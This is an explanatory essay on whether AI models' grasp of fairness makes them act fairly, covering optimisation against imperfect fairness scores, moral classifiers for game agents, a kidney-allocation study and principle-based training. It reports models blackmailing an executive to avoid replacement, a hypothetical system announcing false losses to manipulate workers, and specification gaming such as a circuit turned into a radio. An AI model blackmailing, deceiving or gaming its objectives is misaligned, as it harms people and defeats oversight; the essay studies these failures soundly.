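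Bensinger asked for concrete ways that good language ability would make a superintelligent machine safer. One suggestion was to make systems reason in text that people can read. If the text reflects a system's actual reasoning, this would help people notice when the system identifies an act as unfair but plans it anyway.

Another reply is that training may produce the wrong goal even in a system that understands fairness well. Suppose training favours goals that take less information to specify, with each extra bit halving a goal's odds. If "do what people would find fair" takes 110 bits and "do what gets a high fairness rating" takes 100, the second goal is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. A machine that understands people better might need only 20 bits for the first and 10 for the second, but the odds would be the same because both goals became easier to specify by the same amount.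 These bit counts are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real model, so the argument shows only that understanding may not be enough to make a system act fairly.

Critics of MIRI also asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts preferences and has none of its own. Vojta Kovarik, who sympathises with MIRI, conceded that current models do care about people's preferences. He said the difficulty is getting powerful systems to care robustly, so that they still care in new situations and when they search much harder for ways to reach their goals. He would be more optimistic if there were a model that no user could talk out of its safeguards. Framing the disagreement around robustness is more useful, because researchers can test how a model behaves under pressure but have no agreed test for whether it cares.

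*If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier to care about human concepts?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that human concepts may become tangled up with an AI's drives, but argues that the AI is unlikely to care about them in exactly the right way. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu responded to the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), complaining that their critics have no standard argument for them to answer.

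### When the fairness score becomes the target

A system that searches for acts its model rates as fair can still act unfairly, because the search also finds unfair acts that the model rates as fair by mistake. Such mistakes can be rare among ordinary decisions. Suppose a model correctly labels 95 percent of fair acts and 95 percent of unfair acts. Out of 1,000 ordinary decisions, 900 fair and 100 unfair, it would label 855 of the fair ones and 5 of the unfair ones as fair. Only 5 of the 860 decisions labelled fair, or 0.6 percent, would be unfair.

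Now a firm tells a system to find the cheapest bonus scheme that the score labels fair. Cheating workers saves money, so many unfair schemes will be cheaper than the cheapest fair one. If there are *n* of them and the score's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

and the system will then choose an unfair scheme. The table also shows the result for a score that is right 99 percent of the time:

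| Unfair schemes cheaper than any fair one | Chance of an unfair choice, 95% accuracy | Chance of an unfair choice, 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |
| 500 | almost 100% | 99% |

The system examines unfair schemes until it finds one that the score wrongly rates as fair, even though the score is as accurate as before. A more accurate score only makes the search longer. Real errors, however, are not independent. If the score correctly rates every unfair scheme of a certain kind, searching through more of them is harmless. But if it wrongly rates unfair schemes as fair whenever they have a particular feature, the system can use that feature every time. Izzidien's early fairness vector had a weakness of this kind, since adding "happily" made kicking a baby score higher than helping one.

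A score can also leave out something people care about, as the measure of happiness does in Soares's example of the animatronic figures. If a fairness score ignores need, for instance, the system may choose a scheme that leaves the neediest worker with nothing. Designers may not think of every relevant variable. Soares describes an algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit but instead turned the tracks on its circuit board into a radio, which picked up signals from nearby machines.

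Better forecasts don't fully solve the problem, because people judge an act by what they believe about it. In the Canadian survey, far fewer people objected to a wage cut when the company was losing money. A system designed to cut wages with as few objections as possible could therefore announce false losses, and its forecast of fewer objections would be correct if workers believed the announcement. *New year, new research agenda post* describes the general danger. If designers assume that people can't be manipulated, a machine that maximises what people seem to want will manipulate them, because their high ratings will look like proof that they love being deceived.

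Designers could instead predict how people would judge the wage cut if they knew all the facts, including that the claimed losses were false. This is a better target but harder to learn, because people who have been deceived usually don't know it when they judge.

Searching less hard also helps. If the firm picked at random from the ordinary decisions that pass, the chance of an unfair choice would stay at 0.6 percent. Soares calls such limited optimisation a promising line of research. A person could also review the scheme the system selects, which takes far less work than reviewing hundreds of candidates, though any unfairness in it may be hard for people to see as well.

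### Agents with an artificial conscience

Researchers have tested moral classifiers on agents that play text games. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks and others annotated 25 adventure games to show which actions are morally good or bad. They then took a classifier trained on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS and used it to change how an agent chose its actions:

adjusted value = expected value in the game − penalty, if the classifier rates the action as immoral

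The agent took fewer immoral actions and made about as much progress as before. Replacing the classifier with the human annotations reduced immoral behaviour further, so some of what remained was due to the classifier's mistakes. However, the agents completed only a small part of most games, so the results give little information about what a capable agent would do with the same classifier.

*Do the Rewards Justify the Means?* (2023) introduced MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 interactive stories with more than half a million scenes. A language model labelled the scenes for harms such as deception, betrayal and unfairness. Pan and colleagues found some tension between scoring points and behaving ethically. They instructed language-model agents to behave morally and, as in the earlier study, used a classifier to penalise other agents. Both methods reduced harmful behaviour, though a trade-off with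 points remained. Any unfair act that the labelling model failed to recognise would have counted as harmless.

Both studies show that an imperfect moral classifier can still improve an agent's conduct. They are a weak test of what happens when an agent searches hard for a plan, because their agents chose from short lists of actions written by people or other programs. An agent that can devise and describe its own plans has far more chances to find one the classifier misjudges.

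Later work has made this kind of steering more flexible. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) applies separate classifiers for different harms to agents that have already learned to play, so users can adjust the balance between ethics and points without retraining. Other researchers train the model itself to pursue a moral aim. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained a small language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. One of their rewards penalised betraying a partner who had just cooperated. Some of what the model learned carried over to other simple games. A hand-written rule like this one leaves less room for error than a learned score, but few disputes about fairness are simple enough to be captured by such a rule.

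### Who gets the kidney, and who is to blame

Current models usually act without a separate classifier, so it matters whether they follow the judgements they express. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) tested this in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, using decisions about scarce medical treatment. They gave 12 models scenarios from a 2024 study of people by Chan and colleagues, and tested seven of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In the scenarios, two patients need the same kidney. Patient B used to drink heavily, take drugs or smoke, which can contribute to kidney failure, and Patient A didn't. Patient B has stopped and has the same medical prospects as Patient A.

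When people were asked who should get the kidney, 67.6 percent chose Patient A, 3.2 percent chose Patient B, and the rest preferred to decide at random. Models chose to decide at random 82.6 percent of the time. They chose Patient A in 9.4 percent of answers with reasoning and 24.7 percent of those without.

Hosseini and colleagues describe this as a gap between judgement and consequence, because models agree with people about responsibility but don't let it affect the allocation. In a separate set of scenarios, people and models did give almost identical ratings, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5, for how responsible patients were for their own behaviour. But the ratings that accompanied the allocation decisions, on a scale from 1 to 7, agree much less:

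| Statement | People | Models, all cases | Models, patient knew the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient B was responsible for the behaviour | 5.95 | 5.38 | 6.38 |
| Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure | 5.17 | 3.89 | 5.07 |
| Not getting the kidney would be Patient B's own fault | 4.84 | 2.90 | 3.82 |
| Deciding by the behaviour would be unfair | 3.90 | 5.61 | 5.30 |

Part of the gap is therefore a difference in judgement. Models assigned Patient B much less blame than people did, mainly because they greatly reduced the blame when the patient couldn't have known the risk, while people hardly reduced it. When Patient B did know the risk, models assigned Patient B about as much responsibility for the kidney failure as people did, but still chose Patient A only 24.2 percent of the time, so a difference in blame can't explain the whole gap.

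The models' choices were consistent with their fairness ratings, since they rated deciding by past behaviour as unfair and mostly didn't do it. Hosseini and colleagues contrast this result with studies in which models state one value and act on another. The models gave less weight than people did to whether patients had caused their own need. Many doctors and philosophers would agree with that weighting, so a hospital might prefer the models' answers to a prediction of what most people would answer.

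Written reasoning from five of the configurations supports the same conclusion. Among 279 answers that rated the patient highly responsible and still chose at random, 97 percent acknowledged the responsibility and then gave fairness as a reason to set it aside. However, this figure comes from a keyword search, and a model's stated reason may not have determined its choice.

The preference for chance persisted in several checks. The five models used to test wording chose chance 79.3 percent of the time when the option was "decide randomly" and 73.5 percent when it was "flip a coin". The preference also appeared in scenarios about lung cancer and hip surgery. But when the researchers asked each question without the earlier scenarios and answers in view, random choices fell from 83 to 64 percent. Some of the models' apparent preference for equal chances may therefore come from consistency with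 their previous answers.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, by contrast, models rarely chose to flip a coin. The patients differed in age, health or other features that models could treat as good reasons to choose one over another. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models choose at random only when the patients differ in nothing but blame.

The experiment doesn't test whether models act on their predictions of people's answers, because nobody asked them for those predictions. A model might have been able to predict that two-thirds of people would choose Patient A and still have chosen a lottery. Researchers could test this by asking each model what share of people would choose Patient A and then asking it to decide.

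Other studies find that models act against values they state. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose across social situations and found that the two often diverged. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found only a weak link between reported values and choices in everyday dilemmas, both in models and in people. Such inconsistency therefore does not prove that a model lacks values, unless we conclude the same about people.

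Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports a more troubling case. In invented office scenarios, models from several companies were given information that they were about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Many blackmailed the executive, and some first wrote in their reasoning that doing so was unethical. The scenario was contrived and left the models few alternatives, and the models are now old, but the result still shows that a model can correctly classify an act as wrong and carry it out.

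### Training from written principles

Developers now rely on models' grasp of ordinary ethical words, much as one would expect from Barnett's argument. Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses words like "good" and "ethical" in their normal sense, unless otherwise specified, without defining them. It includes the equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the many values Claude should weigh. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training data, including conversations in which its principles matter, responses that fit them, and rankings of possible responses.

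OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company revised several times in 2025, likewise describes in ordinary language how its models should behave. Its section on fairness states that models should treat similar people and groups consistently. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI teaches models the text of its safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. During training, another model scores the answers using the relevant rules.

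This approach assumes that a model has learned from text how people use words like "fair", well enough to apply them to cases that the document doesn't mention. Early embeddings handled negation too poorly for this. The model doesn't need to predict accurately what share of people would object to an act, since a person can use the word "fair" correctly and still disagree with the majority about the snow shovels.

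The approach doesn't assume that everyone weighs the factors in the same way, but it also doesn't settle how the model should weigh them. The principle "treat similar people consistently" rules out paying Chloe less than Ben for the same reasons that would earn Ben more. It doesn't determine whether the warehouse manager should divide the bonus by orders packed or by need, because both rules treat similar people consistently but differ in which similarities count. The model's weighting has to come from its training text, the examples its developers chose, or the preferences of the people who rated its answers.

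When one model is trained on another's scores, training pushes it towards answers that the scoring model rates as fair. If the scoring model rates decisions as fair because they are explained politely, training will reward politeness, and the trained model may learn to explain unfair decisions courteously. Developers can check samples by hand and use several scoring models, but models trained on much the same text may make the same errors.

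Anthropic doesn't assume the training will succeed. In its constitution, it asks Claude for now to prioritise not undermining human oversight over its broader ethical judgement, because training might give a model mistaken values without anyone noticing. A model with such values could still describe fairness correctly when asked, so its answers alone wouldn't reveal the problem.
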